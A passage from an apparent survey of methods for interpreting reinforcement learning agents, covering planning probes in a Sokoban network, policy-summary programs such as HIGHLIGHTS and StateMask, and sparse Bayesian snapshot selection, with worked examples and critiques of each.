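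Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began by guessing what a plan would have to contain. They chose two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They then trained *probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to predict each concept from the network's activity. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to compute the route itself, and probes given the plain board instead did much worse.

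Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw the agent's plan as arrows on the board and watch it form. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a path that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues decided against saliency maps because these can depend on subjective interpretation, and cited Atrey and colleagues.

To show that the agent used these plans, the researchers designed 50 levels with a short and a long route, then rotated and mirrored them to make 400. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route. When they altered the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of the levels that tested its own path and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of the others. Random alterations of the same size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

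In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) analysed the same type of network and found a plan that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of how the network makes its plans. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, a strong value on a square meant that the agent or a box would later move from there, often in one particular direction. Another 16 represented the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 had no clear meaning. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved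 fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

The researchers then examined the weights that connect the channels. Planning takes place in roughly this order:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
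4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

This account led to discoveries that would have been hard to make by watching ordinary play. The agent usually pushes a box along the shortest route because the network usually finishes that plan first. Anyone watching would mistake this for a preference for short routes. When the researchers gave the network two partly finished plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing, the agent chose the longer one.

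The account also suggested a way to fix one of the agent's failures. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards and failed a certain zigzag puzzle on boards larger than 15 by 15, because the values along a path faded with distance. Increasing the relevant weights by a fifth let it solve such puzzles on boards up to 25 by 25.

The strongest argument for labour-intensive analysis is that an explanation of the weights can apply to situations nobody has recorded, and the number of channels stays at 96 whether the agent plays for an hour or a year. The effort may be well worth it when many people will use the same network, or when the question is how the agent decides.

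The explanation is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a wall sometimes changes its plan. DRC is also unusually easy to study, because its channels have the same layout as the board.

The findings carried over well to other copies of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points, labelled their channels with a simple program, and found similar path channels and mechanisms for extending paths. Bush and colleagues found signs of the same kind of planning in DRC networks of other sizes and, more tentatively, in a different type of network without memory.

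The method was harder to apply to a new game because the researchers had to guess the concepts again, although the general procedure carried over. When Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on a small version of Pac-Man, they found little evidence of the movement concept that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode a different movement concept that covered only the next 16 steps. They describe these results as very preliminary.

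The interpreter may not need to be human. In Du and Chung (2026), *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, a team of AI agents investigated whether the trained Sokoban network plans, without access to Bush and colleagues' results or the web. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of the original study's 11 main findings. They were good at finding the plan but weaker at altering it, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other systems using the same models recovered only 6 to 19 per cent of the findings, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. People still supplied the question and the experimental set-up.

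### Items, minutes and repetitions

The methods differ on all three factors of inspection cost.

| Method | Items to read | Time per item | What has to be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | One per decision | Seconds, or a fraction of a second in a video | All maps, for each new agent or stage of training |
| t-SNE plot with hand-made features | One plot with about ten groups of states | Long, since the reader explores each group | The plot for each agent, the features for each game |
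| Attribution with named objects | A few labels, then each recording of interest | Moderate, since the reader goes step by step | The labels, for each new network |
| Testing a claim by changing the game | One experiment per claim | Very long | The experiment, for each new agent |
| Reverse-engineering | 96 channels and their connections in the Sokoban network | Very long | Part of the labelling for a similar network, most of the work for a new game |

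When a person has to test the ideas that saliency maps suggest, most of the effort goes into the experiments rather than into reading the maps. The t-SNE plot and the Sokoban analysis involve far fewer items, but each item takes far more time. They may still take less time overall. If each of the 96 channels took ten minutes to label, the labelling would take 16 hours, compared with 150 hours for the maps from one hour of Atari play. Working out the connections would take longer, and a bigger network would have more channels.

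The formula also leaves out preparation, which took up much of the researchers' effort. Zahavy and colleagues wrote feature extractors, Bush and colleagues designed levels, and Atrey and colleagues depended on rewritten games. A laboratory that trains fifty agents for one game can use the same tools for all of them, but for a single agent in a new game, building the tools may take longer than reading the results.

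## Showing only the decisions that matter most

People can inspect an agent with less effort if they see only a *policy summary*, a small set of states or trajectories that shows how the agent behaves overall, usually as a few short video clips. A summary needs no saliency maps or hand-made labels, and anyone who knows the game can watch it. But most of what an agent does is routine, like the hour a self-driving car spends stuck in traffic in Amir and Amir's example, so a summary is only useful if a program can pick out the moments worth seeing.

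### Scoring a state by what is at stake

HIGHLIGHTS, the program by Amir and Amir, picks moments by their *state importance*:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over all actions available in state s. A high score means the worst action would bring the agent much less future reward than the best one. The measure comes from research in which one program teaches another and has to decide when to give advice.

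The table shows invented Q-values for a self-driving car in three situations. It also gives two variants of the score, which subtract the average or the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest.

| Situation | Keep speed | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, middle lane | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
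| Car in front brakes hard | −2.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Open road, barrier on the left | 9.0 | 8.8 | −4.0 | 8.9 | 13.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |

State importance ranks the barrier above the emergency. Steering into a barrier would be a disaster, but no competent driver would consider it, and the other three actions are about equally good. A clip of this moment would show a car driving straight ahead. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem, which gets worse as the number of actions grows because at least one action is more likely to be absurd. The measure is still in use. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a version that calls a state critical when the gap between the highest and lowest action scores exceeds a threshold.

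Subtracting the average reduces the effect of the absurd action, and subtracting the second-best Q-value removes it. Huber and colleagues proposed the second-best version, and *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) later used it. This version fails when there are two good ways out of a dangerous situation. Suppose braking and steering left would both avoid the car in front, with Q-values of 8.0 and 7.9, while the other two actions would cause a crash. The score would be 0.1, the same as on the open road.

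All three versions rely on the agent's own estimates. If a Ms. Pacman agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-values next to a ghost will be almost equal, and the program will skip the moment that would reveal the problem. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents, so that a better agent can flag situations that a weaker one does not recognize as important.

### From scores to clips

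Once it can score states, HIGHLIGHTS needs only one pass through the agent's games. With the settings Amir and Amir used for Ms. Pacman, it works like this:

1. The program lets the trained agent play and keeps a running record of the last 40 states and actions.
2. It computes the importance of each new state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five entries, the state goes in. If the summary is full, the state has to score higher than the lowest entry, which it then replaces.
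4. After ten more states, the program saves its record as a clip. The viewer will see the important state, the 29 before it and the ten after it.
5. To stop clips from overlapping, the program considers no other state until 50 steps after the last addition.
6. After 50 games, it outputs the five clips that remain.

The summary includes the surrounding states because a single action means little without context. It contains 200 states in total, which would last about 13 seconds at the Atari rate of 15 decisions a second. The program scores states as the agent plays, so it does not need to store complete games.

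The 50-step gap can make the program miss a better moment. If a state with a score of 5 enters the summary and a state with a score of 9 follows 20 steps later, the program skips the second state, and the clip ends before reaching it. This is most likely at the start, when the summary has free places and any state can enter. Over 50 games, the agent will probably meet a common situation again, but it may not meet an unusual one twice.

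Repetition is a more frequent problem. The most important states in Ms. Pacman include those in which a ghost is very close, so five clips chosen by score alone could all show narrow escapes. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes step 3. It finds the summary entry most similar to the new state and replaces that entry if the new state scores higher.

Suppose the summary contains a clip of the agent escaping a ghost, with a score of 14, and a clip of it eating a power pill, with a score of 6. The agent then escapes again, with a score of 12. HIGHLIGHTS would replace the power pill clip with the second escape. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the two escapes and keeps the one that scored 14, so the power pill clip stays in the summary.

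HIGHLIGHTS-DIV needs a measure of how similar two states are. This is easy to define when a few numbers describe each state, as in Amir and Amir's version of the game, which used seven features. The rule can also reject a state unlike any in the summary, because it compares each state with its nearest match even when the two have little in common. If a completely new situation scores 8 and its nearest match is the escape that scored 14, the program discards the new situation and keeps the power pill, which scored 6.

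Neither version considers how often a situation occurs, so a clip may show something the agent does every minute or something it did once in 50 games. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, recommend telling viewers how likely each state is. They also argue that the right selection depends on the viewer's purpose, such as choosing between two agents or working alongside one.

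### Critical states

The version of the score that subtracts the average comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. They call a state *critical* if acting at random would be much worse than taking the best action:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The threshold t replaces the fixed budget of HIGHLIGHTS, so the number of critical states depends on the agent and the task. In Pong, a state is critical when the ball has almost reached the agent's paddle.

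Huang and colleagues also define critical states for agents without Q-values, using *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. A state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold, because the agent then strongly prefers a few actions.

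This definition works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice makes no difference, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. An agent trained only to maximize reward may always move its paddle up while the ball is flying away, because up has a Q-value of 0.701 and down has 0.700. Every state then looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, a training method that also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can without losing much reward.

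Even with this method, they found the Q-value definition more reliable, partly because many simulators clip actions that are too large. If the strongest possible turn is 1, steering commands of 2, 5 and 9 all have the same effect. An agent can earn its reward for randomness by choosing among such commands while always making the same sharp turn. Its entropy is high, so the program misses a moment when the turn may have been essential.

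Critical states show what an agent treats as important, and Huang and colleagues want viewers to compare this with their own judgement. They imagine a self-driving car whose critical states include stopping at a pedestrian crossing with nobody on it. Viewers can see from this example that the car has learned something wrong about driving, even though stopping there causes no accident. They will find it harder to notice that a situation is missing from the set, such as a pedestrian crossing the road where there is no marked crossing.

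### Common, rare and puzzling moments

A moment can be worth seeing even if little depends on it. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, log how often an agent visits each state, what it does there and where it ends up. Their program uses this log and the agent's value estimates to extract several kinds of moments, which they call *interestingness elements*. Each kind can include moments from which the viewer learns little.

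| Element | How the program finds it | A poor choice it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent states | Counts visits | A remote corner of a maze that has nothing to do with reaching the exit |
| Certain and uncertain states | Measures how evenly the agent spreads its actions | A junction where all routes are equally quick |
| Minima and maxima | Finds states whose value is no higher, or no lower, than that of any state observed to follow them | A bad situation that arose by chance and not from anything the agent did |
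| Sequences | Searches for a likely path from a minimum to a maximum | A recovery that hides how often the agent fails to recover |

To measure uncertainty, the program divides the entropy of the agent's actions by its highest possible value:

ξ = −Σ p ln p / ln N

Here p is the share of visits on which the agent took a given action, and N is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the agent always took the same action and 1 if it took every action equally often. An agent that took one of four actions 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent would score 0.68.

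Huang and colleagues use nearly the same quantity to leave out states with high entropy, because the agent has no strong preference there, while Sequeira and Gervasio show those states because the agent may need help or more training. Both readings can be correct. If training rewarded randomness, an even spread of actions probably means the choice hardly matters. If the log includes the training period, as Sequeira and Gervasio allow, an even spread may mean the agent found the situation hard to learn.

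Sequeira and Gervasio tested the elements on agents for Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping onto logs. One agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the standard 200. In 2,000 test games, it never died in the river and never completed the first level. It lost 3,604 of its 6,000 lives to cars and the rest because it ran out of moves. The widest gaps between its Q-values are probably at the water's edge, where a wrong jump brings the 10,000 penalty, so HIGHLIGHTS might fill its summary with clips of the riverbank. Clips of the agent's most frequent states would be more likely to show what it does the rest of the time.

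Counting visits was practical because these agents can encounter at most 1,296 states. Each state consists of what lies in four directions, with six possibilities for each. For a Pong agent that learns from raw images, almost every count would be 1 unless the researchers first grouped similar states.

### Where two agents disagree

Someone choosing between two agents may benefit most from seeing the moments where the agents act differently. Amitai and Amir point out that two good agents are likely to agree on which states are important and what to do in them. HIGHLIGHTS could then produce almost identical summaries for agents that behave differently elsewhere.

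The DISAGREEMENTS program runs two agents in the same simulated game. One agent, the leader, controls the play. At each step, the program checks what the other agent would have done. If the actions differ, it lets the other agent take over for a few steps, records what happens, and then returns the game to the point of disagreement, where the leader resumes play. The program later repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.

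This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them. The agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so the program first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1. It then adds the two agents' values for the last state on each branch, and the difference between the two sums is the disagreement's score. If the agents value the last state on the leader's branch at 0.8 and 0.7 and the last state on the other branch at 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

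Amitai and Amir score a disagreement by the last state each agent reaches, because a disagreement can seem important when it happens but have no lasting effect. In their example, one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right. Each agent rates the other's choice as poor, but a few seconds later both cars are in the same place. A score based on the moment of disagreement would include this case in the summary, but its last-state score is zero.

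But the last-state score leaves out everything that happens along the way. If one of the cars passes dangerously close to a cyclist before rejoining the other's path, the disagreement still scores zero. Amitai and Amir also used short branches, five steps for Frogger and ten for motorway driving, so later consequences count only if the agents' value estimates reflect them.

The final summary contains five disagreements, each ten states long for Frogger and 20 for driving. It is about as long as a HIGHLIGHTS summary, but it describes a pair of agents instead of one, so a person choosing among ten agents would have 45 pairs to compare.

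### Learning which steps decided the result

Q-values are predictions, and an outside inspector may not have access to them. A different group of methods works from recorded games and tries to find the time steps that decided the final result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, use only the states, the agent's actions and the rewards. Their method trains a separate model to predict how each game ended:

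1. A neural network with a memory reads a game step by step and produces a list of numbers that describes each step. A small extra network turns the last list into a description of the whole game.
2. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that makes predictions based on similarity to known cases, converts each step into a single number, f. It takes into account how similar the steps are to one another and how similar the games are.
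3. The model predicts the final reward as a weighted sum, y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, with one weight for each time step.
4. Training adjusts all the parts together until the predictions match the recorded results. The steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

An exact calculation would be very slow for long games because its running time grows with the cube of their length. EDGE therefore uses a limited number of representative points instead of all the recorded steps.

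To test such explanations, Guo and colleagues replay a recorded game up to the longest unbroken run of steps that the method marked as important. They replace the agent's actions during that run with random ones, let the agent finish the game, and measure how much the final reward changes. The fidelity score is

log(length of run ÷ length of game) − log(change in reward ÷ largest possible change)

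Lower scores are better because they mean a short run had a large effect on the reward. If random actions during 10 of 200 steps change the reward by half the possible amount, the score is log 0.05 − log 0.5, or about −2.3. If they change it by only 5 per cent of the possible amount, the score is 0.

EDGE had the best scores in all three main test games: a penalty shoot-out, Pong, and a contest in which one simulated robot tries to run past another. The alternatives included models with built-in attention weights and saliency methods applied to a reward-predicting network.

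The researchers also looked for steps that were important across 2,000 winning games and made the agent act randomly at the top 30 in new games. In Pong, this reduced the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points with EDGE's steps and by 20 to 30 points with the other methods' steps. In the running contest, the reduction was 35.1 points with EDGE's steps and 33.9 with the next-best method's, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs.

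EDGE uses the same weights for every game, so it treats the 50th step as equally important in each. This is reasonable if games follow a similar course. But if the agent hits the ball at step 50 in one game and at step 80 in another, a large weight on step 50 will highlight a moment in the second game when the ball may be far from the paddle. Guo and colleagues propose either adding steps that correlate strongly with the important ones in a particular game, or using separate weights for each game.

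A moment can also predict the result without having caused it. In a lost Pong rally, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. Those steps strongly predict the loss, but by then it may have been too late for any action to prevent it. A viewer who wants to know what went wrong needs to see the earlier movement that left the paddle out of position.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) applies a similar idea to video. The method trains a network to predict an episode's total reward, then masks parts of the episode to find the states the prediction depends on. Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that such methods depend on the quality of the games collected beforehand and are limited in judging states those games do not contain.

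### Replacing the unimportant actions

Instead of predicting results from recordings, a program can interfere with the agent and see what happens. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the *mask*, to decide at each step whether the agent may act normally or has to take a random action. The mask has to randomize actions without changing the agent's average total reward:

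minimize |reward of the masked agent − reward of the original agent|

The agent does not change. The mask learns by reinforcement learning, with the agent as part of its environment. In Pong, the mask can safely randomize the agent's movements just after the agent has hit the ball, but doing so just before the ball returns would probably lose the point. The more often the mask leaves the agent's action unchanged in a state, the more important the state is.

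A mask that never randomized a step would leave the reward unchanged and explain nothing, so the training objective can include a bonus for randomizing more steps. The researchers set this bonus to zero in five of the ten games, and they report that its size made little difference to fidelity in the two games where they varied it.

The masks preserved the agents' performance fairly well. The average change in reward was 5.17 per cent, ranging from none in a pole-balancing task to 14.98 per cent in the card game DouDizhu. StateMask also had better fidelity scores than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in all ten games. When the researchers randomized the 10 per cent of steps that each method ranked highest, the agents' win rates fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

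| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Best − average Q-value | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 | 0.4 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 0.3 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 |

Cheng and colleagues say EDGE is weak in complex games because its statistical model is hard to fit to long games. They also argue that value estimates change too little from one step to the next to single out particular moments.

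The last column of the table should not count against HIGHLIGHTS. Cheng and colleagues cite both HIGHLIGHTS and critical states as sources for the method in that column, but the method ranks states by V(s), the total reward the agent expects, while HIGHLIGHTS ranks them by the gap between the best and worst actions. In Pong, V(s) may be highest when the ball is about to pass the opponent and the agent's own movements no longer matter, which would explain the drop of only 0.4 points. The Q-value column is closer to critical states, although it weights its average by how often the agent takes each action.

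The tests also favour StateMask, since they measure the effect of random actions on reward, which is what the mask learns to control. They are good evidence that it finds steps where random actions lower the reward, but weaker evidence that it finds the steps a person would learn most from.

StateMask can miss important decisions whose effects cancel out. Suppose an agent makes a brilliant move early in a game and a serious mistake later. The mask could replace both with random actions without changing the total reward, because the loss from the first would offset the gain from the second. It would then mark both decisions as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it for future work.

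A ranking of time steps also needs a cutoff. The top 10 per cent of an hour of Atari play is 5,400 decisions, and reading a saliency map for each would take 15 hours at ten seconds per map. Grouping neighbouring steps into clips would greatly reduce this time, but showing only a few clips would still require a rule for choosing among them, such as the one in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

*RICE* (2024) reports masks that are much more efficient to train than StateMask's and have similar fidelity. It also uses the important states to improve agents that have stopped making progress.

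*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the idea to several agents that, while learning, share information about the states they have masked. Maliha and Hougen report that, in Pong, taking random actions at the steps their method selects reduces the reward by 15.1 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for EDGE and 12.4 per cent for StateMask.

This comparison may be unreliable. EDGE beats StateMask in all four games, which contradicts the earlier results for Pong, Connect 4 and DouDizhu. Several of the other methods' scores are identical to two decimal places in three or four games, which is unlikely if the researchers measured each one separately. The average reward for Pong is 22.5, although a standard game ends at 21 points. Maliha and Hougen also describe their method's drop in reward as the smallest, but their own figures show it is the largest.

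It is less clear how well masks work for agents that are still learning. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) argues that StateMask and RICE depend on a sufficiently developed policy, but Cheng and colleagues report good results for some agents that had not finished training. A mask also applies to only one version of the policy, so a researcher who follows an agent through training needs a new mask at each stage.

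## Keeping only the moments from which the rest can be reconstructed

A set of moments is *representative* if someone who has seen it can work out what the agent does in the moments left out. Representative moments often differ from important ones. HIGHLIGHTS would give a low score to the states just after a Pong agent hits the ball, but these make up a large part of the game, and a person who never sees them will not know whether the paddle returns to the middle, drifts or stays put. Conversely, the repeated narrow escapes in Ms. Pacman score highly but soon add nothing new.

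Dao and Lee's argument about human effort lacked a test for when a person has seen enough. Representativeness provides one, because a set of moments is large enough once a reader can reconstruct the rest from it to the required accuracy. The size of that set depends on what the reader has to reconstruct, such as the features the agent uses, its actions or its value estimates. It also depends on the reader, which in most of this research is a computer program standing in for a person.

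### Covering each feature once

Ribeiro and colleagues call the rule that fills LIME's budget of B explanations *submodular pick*. It works like this:

1. LIME explains every example in the dataset. The results form a table with one row per example and one column per feature, and each cell holds the size of that feature's weight in that explanation.
2. Each feature gets an overall importance, which is the square root of the sum of its column.
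3. The coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations.
4. The program picks the example that adds the most coverage, then the one that adds the most to that, and so on until it has B examples.

The table shows an invented case with five decisions by a Pong agent. A 1 means that the feature influenced the decision.

| Decision | Ball | Own paddle | Opposing paddle | Top wall | Score display | Coverage on its own |
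|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Importance of feature | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

With a budget of two, the program picks B first. A, C and D would then add nothing, because the ball and the agent's own paddle already appear in B. E adds 2, so the program picks it second, even though ranking the decisions by their individual coverage would put E last.

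"Submodular" means that the coverage an example adds can shrink but never grow as the set gets larger. Finding the best possible set is impractical for large datasets, but with a submodular measure, repeatedly picking the example that adds the most coverage achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rule on people who had to choose between two classifiers of messages about religion. One correctly classified 94.0 per cent of held-out messages but only 57.3 per cent of web pages from elsewhere. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent, so anyone who judged by accuracy on held-out messages would have chosen the worse classifier. People who saw six explanations chosen by submodular pick identified the better classifier much more often than people who saw six chosen at random.

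Choosing examples with submodular pick also helped in the word-marking experiment. From the same number of explanations, each chain of readers removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 when the examples were random, and the classifiers improved more.

The rule is harder to apply to agents that learn from images. Each column has to mean the same thing in every row. This works for words but not for image patches, because the top-left patch may show a ball in one image and nothing in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, but leave this for future work. A researcher could instead name the objects in the game, as in the table, but Zahavy and colleagues spent much of their time on that kind of preparation.

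A set that covers every feature the agent uses could also fail to show the person what the agent does with those features. For example, a Pong agent probably looks at the ball and its own paddle both when it moves up and when it moves down. Once the set contains a decision to move up, a decision to move down would add no coverage.

### Summaries that let a reader predict the rest

Reconstructing the agent's actions is a more direct aim. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the k pairs of state and action from which a reader could best reconstruct the whole policy:

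maximize similarity(policy the reader infers from the summary, agent's policy), with k pairs in the summary

To compute this, a program needs a model of how the reader generalizes. Lage and colleagues compare two.

An *imitation learning* reader assumes that the agent will do what it did in similar states. The program builds a summary for this reader one state at a time, each time adding the state after which the reader makes the fewest wrong predictions about the other states.

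An *inverse reinforcement learning* reader infers the agent's goal by looking for rewards that would make its actions sensible, then uses those rewards to calculate the best actions in other states. The program gives this reader short trajectories that rule out as many wrong guesses about the rewards as possible.

One test environment was a nine-by-nine grid of coloured tiles, and each colour carried a reward between −100 and 100. If the agent walks around a red tile to reach a blue one, an imitation reader learns what to expect near a similar arrangement of tiles. An inverse reinforcement learning reader learns that blue is worth more than red, which is useful everywhere on the grid.

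In simulations, a summary usually worked best for the kind of reader it was made for. The table gives the share of correct predictions on states outside the summary, for the four summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people. The second environment simulates HIV treatment. Each state consists of six blood measurements, and the agent decides which of two drugs to give, if any.

| Summary made for | Grid: imitation reader | Grid: inverse RL reader | HIV: imitation reader | HIV: inverse RL reader |
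|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation reader | 63% | 20% | 89% | 44% |
| Inverse RL reader | 24% | 91% | 76% | 91% |

Random guesses on the grid would be right 20 per cent of the time, so the summary made for an imitation reader was useless to the other kind of reader. The researchers chose these summaries partly because they showed the contrast, so the typical gap may be smaller.

The researchers then recruited 147 people online. Each saw one summary, practised on three predictions and made nine more. In the HIV task, which hid the names of the disease and drugs, people who saw the imitation summary got 45 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for the other summary and 25 per cent for guessing. This fits their written reasoning, in which 78 per cent said they compared new cases with the ones shown.

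On the grid, the choice of summary made no difference, as people got 38 per cent right with one and 37 per cent with the other. How they reasoned mattered much more. Participants who described working out the agent's goal, such as heading for blue squares, got 66 per cent right, while those who described matching similar cases got 27 per cent. These groups are small, because most people's descriptions were too vague to classify. Some participants thought the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that its behaviour depended only on colour.

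These results weaken the case for summaries built around a fixed model of the reader. People used different methods on the same task and paid attention to features that neither model included. Even with the better HIV summary, they got more than half of the nine predictions wrong, while the simulated imitation reader got 67 per cent of them right. Whether a summary is enough to reconstruct the policy therefore depends on who is reading it.

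A neural network can learn some tasks from very few examples. *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) describes a program that evolves sets of just four state-action pairs. A new network trained on one of these sets performs competitively in tasks such as controlling a simulated body, and the sets also work for networks of many other designs. But the program invents the four states rather than taking them from play. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025), which uses a similar approach, points out that such states need not be in or near the range of states the environment can produce. The most informative picture for a network learning Pong might not look like Pong. However, *Behaviour Distillation* reports that pictures of its sets can give people insight into a task.

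### How a statistical model decides what to keep

Dao's approach keeps real moments but uses a statistical model as the reader. The model comes from Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*. It predicts a value for a new example x by comparing x with stored examples:

prediction = w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …

Here k is the *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two examples are, and each stored example has a weight w. Training starts with every example in the data as a candidate and drives most of the weights to zero, so the model needs only the examples with nonzero weights.

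Tipping illustrates this with 100 points along a wavy curve. The model kept nine and reproduced the others to within 0.007, on a curve that peaks at 1. In a task with two overlapping classes, it kept four of 100 examples. These lay some distance from the boundary between the classes, and Tipping describes them as more "prototypical" than the borderline cases that a rival method kept. This is encouraging for showing the kept examples to people, because typical cases are usually easier to understand than borderline ones.

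The model decides whether to keep an example by comparing two numbers. The *quality factor*, q, measures how well the example lines up with whatever the other kept examples fail to explain. The *sparsity factor*, s, depends on how much the example overlaps with them. The rule is

keep the example if q² > s; otherwise remove it

If the other examples and random noise already accounted for all the values, q² would equal s on average. To be kept, an example must therefore explain more than we would expect by chance.

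For example, suppose three moments of play have Q-values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0, the noise variance is 0.1, and the model has not kept any moments yet. A candidate has a similarity of 1 to each of the first two moments and 0 to the third.

- s = (1² + 1² + 0²) ÷ 0.1 = 20
- q = (1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0) ÷ 0.1 = 14, so q² = 196

The model keeps the candidate. If the first two Q-values had been only 0.1, q² would have been 4 and the model would have left it out. Once the model includes the candidate, an exact copy of it has q² and s both equal to about 2.04, so the model leaves the copy out. If the kernel measures similarity well, the rule removes repetition without anyone having to define what counts as the same situation.

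Testing every candidate at once would be slow. *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models* (Tipping and Faul, 2003) introduced a much faster version that adds and removes candidates one at a time, and Dao's programs follow this procedure.

The number of examples kept depends heavily on the kernel. Tipping ran the model on 240 examples with ten input variables, five of which had no effect on the answer. With a kernel that treated all ten variables alike, the model kept 59.4 examples on average. When the kernel could learn a separate scale for each variable, the model kept 11.5, and the error fell from 2.80 to 0.27. The data were equally complicated in both cases, so the number of examples kept reflects the choice of kernel as well as the complexity of the data.

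### DRL-Monitor

In 2018, Dao, Mishra and Lee, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording*, applied this method to an agent while it was learning. Their program, DRL-Monitor, runs alongside a double deep Q-network, a variant of Mnih and colleagues' agent that uses two networks to make its value estimates more reliable. The program works as follows:

1. For each moment of play, it takes the outputs of the agent's last hidden layer. This list of numbers is the network's own description of the screen.
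2. It turns each action into coordinates, such as [−1, 0] for left and [0, 1] for up, so that it can measure how far apart two actions are.
3. It calculates the similarity of two moments by multiplying the similarity of their screens by the similarity of their actions. Two moments are similar only if both match.
4. It fits the sparse model to the agent's Q-values, using recent experience together with the snapshots already in storage. The moments that survive are candidates for storage.
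5. It discards all the candidates if the model fits badly. For the Atari games, the model's error had to be less than a tenth of the error from always guessing the average Q-value.
6. It stores each remaining candidate permanently as an image, an action and a weight. If a candidate has a similarity above 0.99 to a stored snapshot, the program updates that snapshot's weight instead of adding a new one.

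The multiplication in step 3 increases the number of snapshots. If two screens are almost identical but the agent moves up in one and down in the other, the program treats them as different moments and may store both.

By the end of training, the program had stored 764 snapshots for Pong and 993 for Ms. Pacman. Only 221 of the Pong snapshots and 236 of the Ms. Pacman snapshots were active, meaning their weights were not close to zero. The inactive snapshots mattered to the agent's estimates earlier in training. Someone who wants to understand only the finished Pong agent could therefore start with the 221 active snapshots, though following its development might require all 764.

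Dao and colleagues looked mainly at the three snapshots with the largest weights at each stage. They marked an action in green if its snapshot had a positive weight and in red if the weight was negative. In a maze, the snapshots near the goal had the highest weights, while those on the right-hand side, which the agent had rarely explored, had low weights. Snapshots with negative weights appeared in the early and middle stages of training, but only positive ones were active at the end. In Pong, three very similar snapshots matched the moment when the agent played its winning shot, which the researchers took as a sign of a strong preference for that action.

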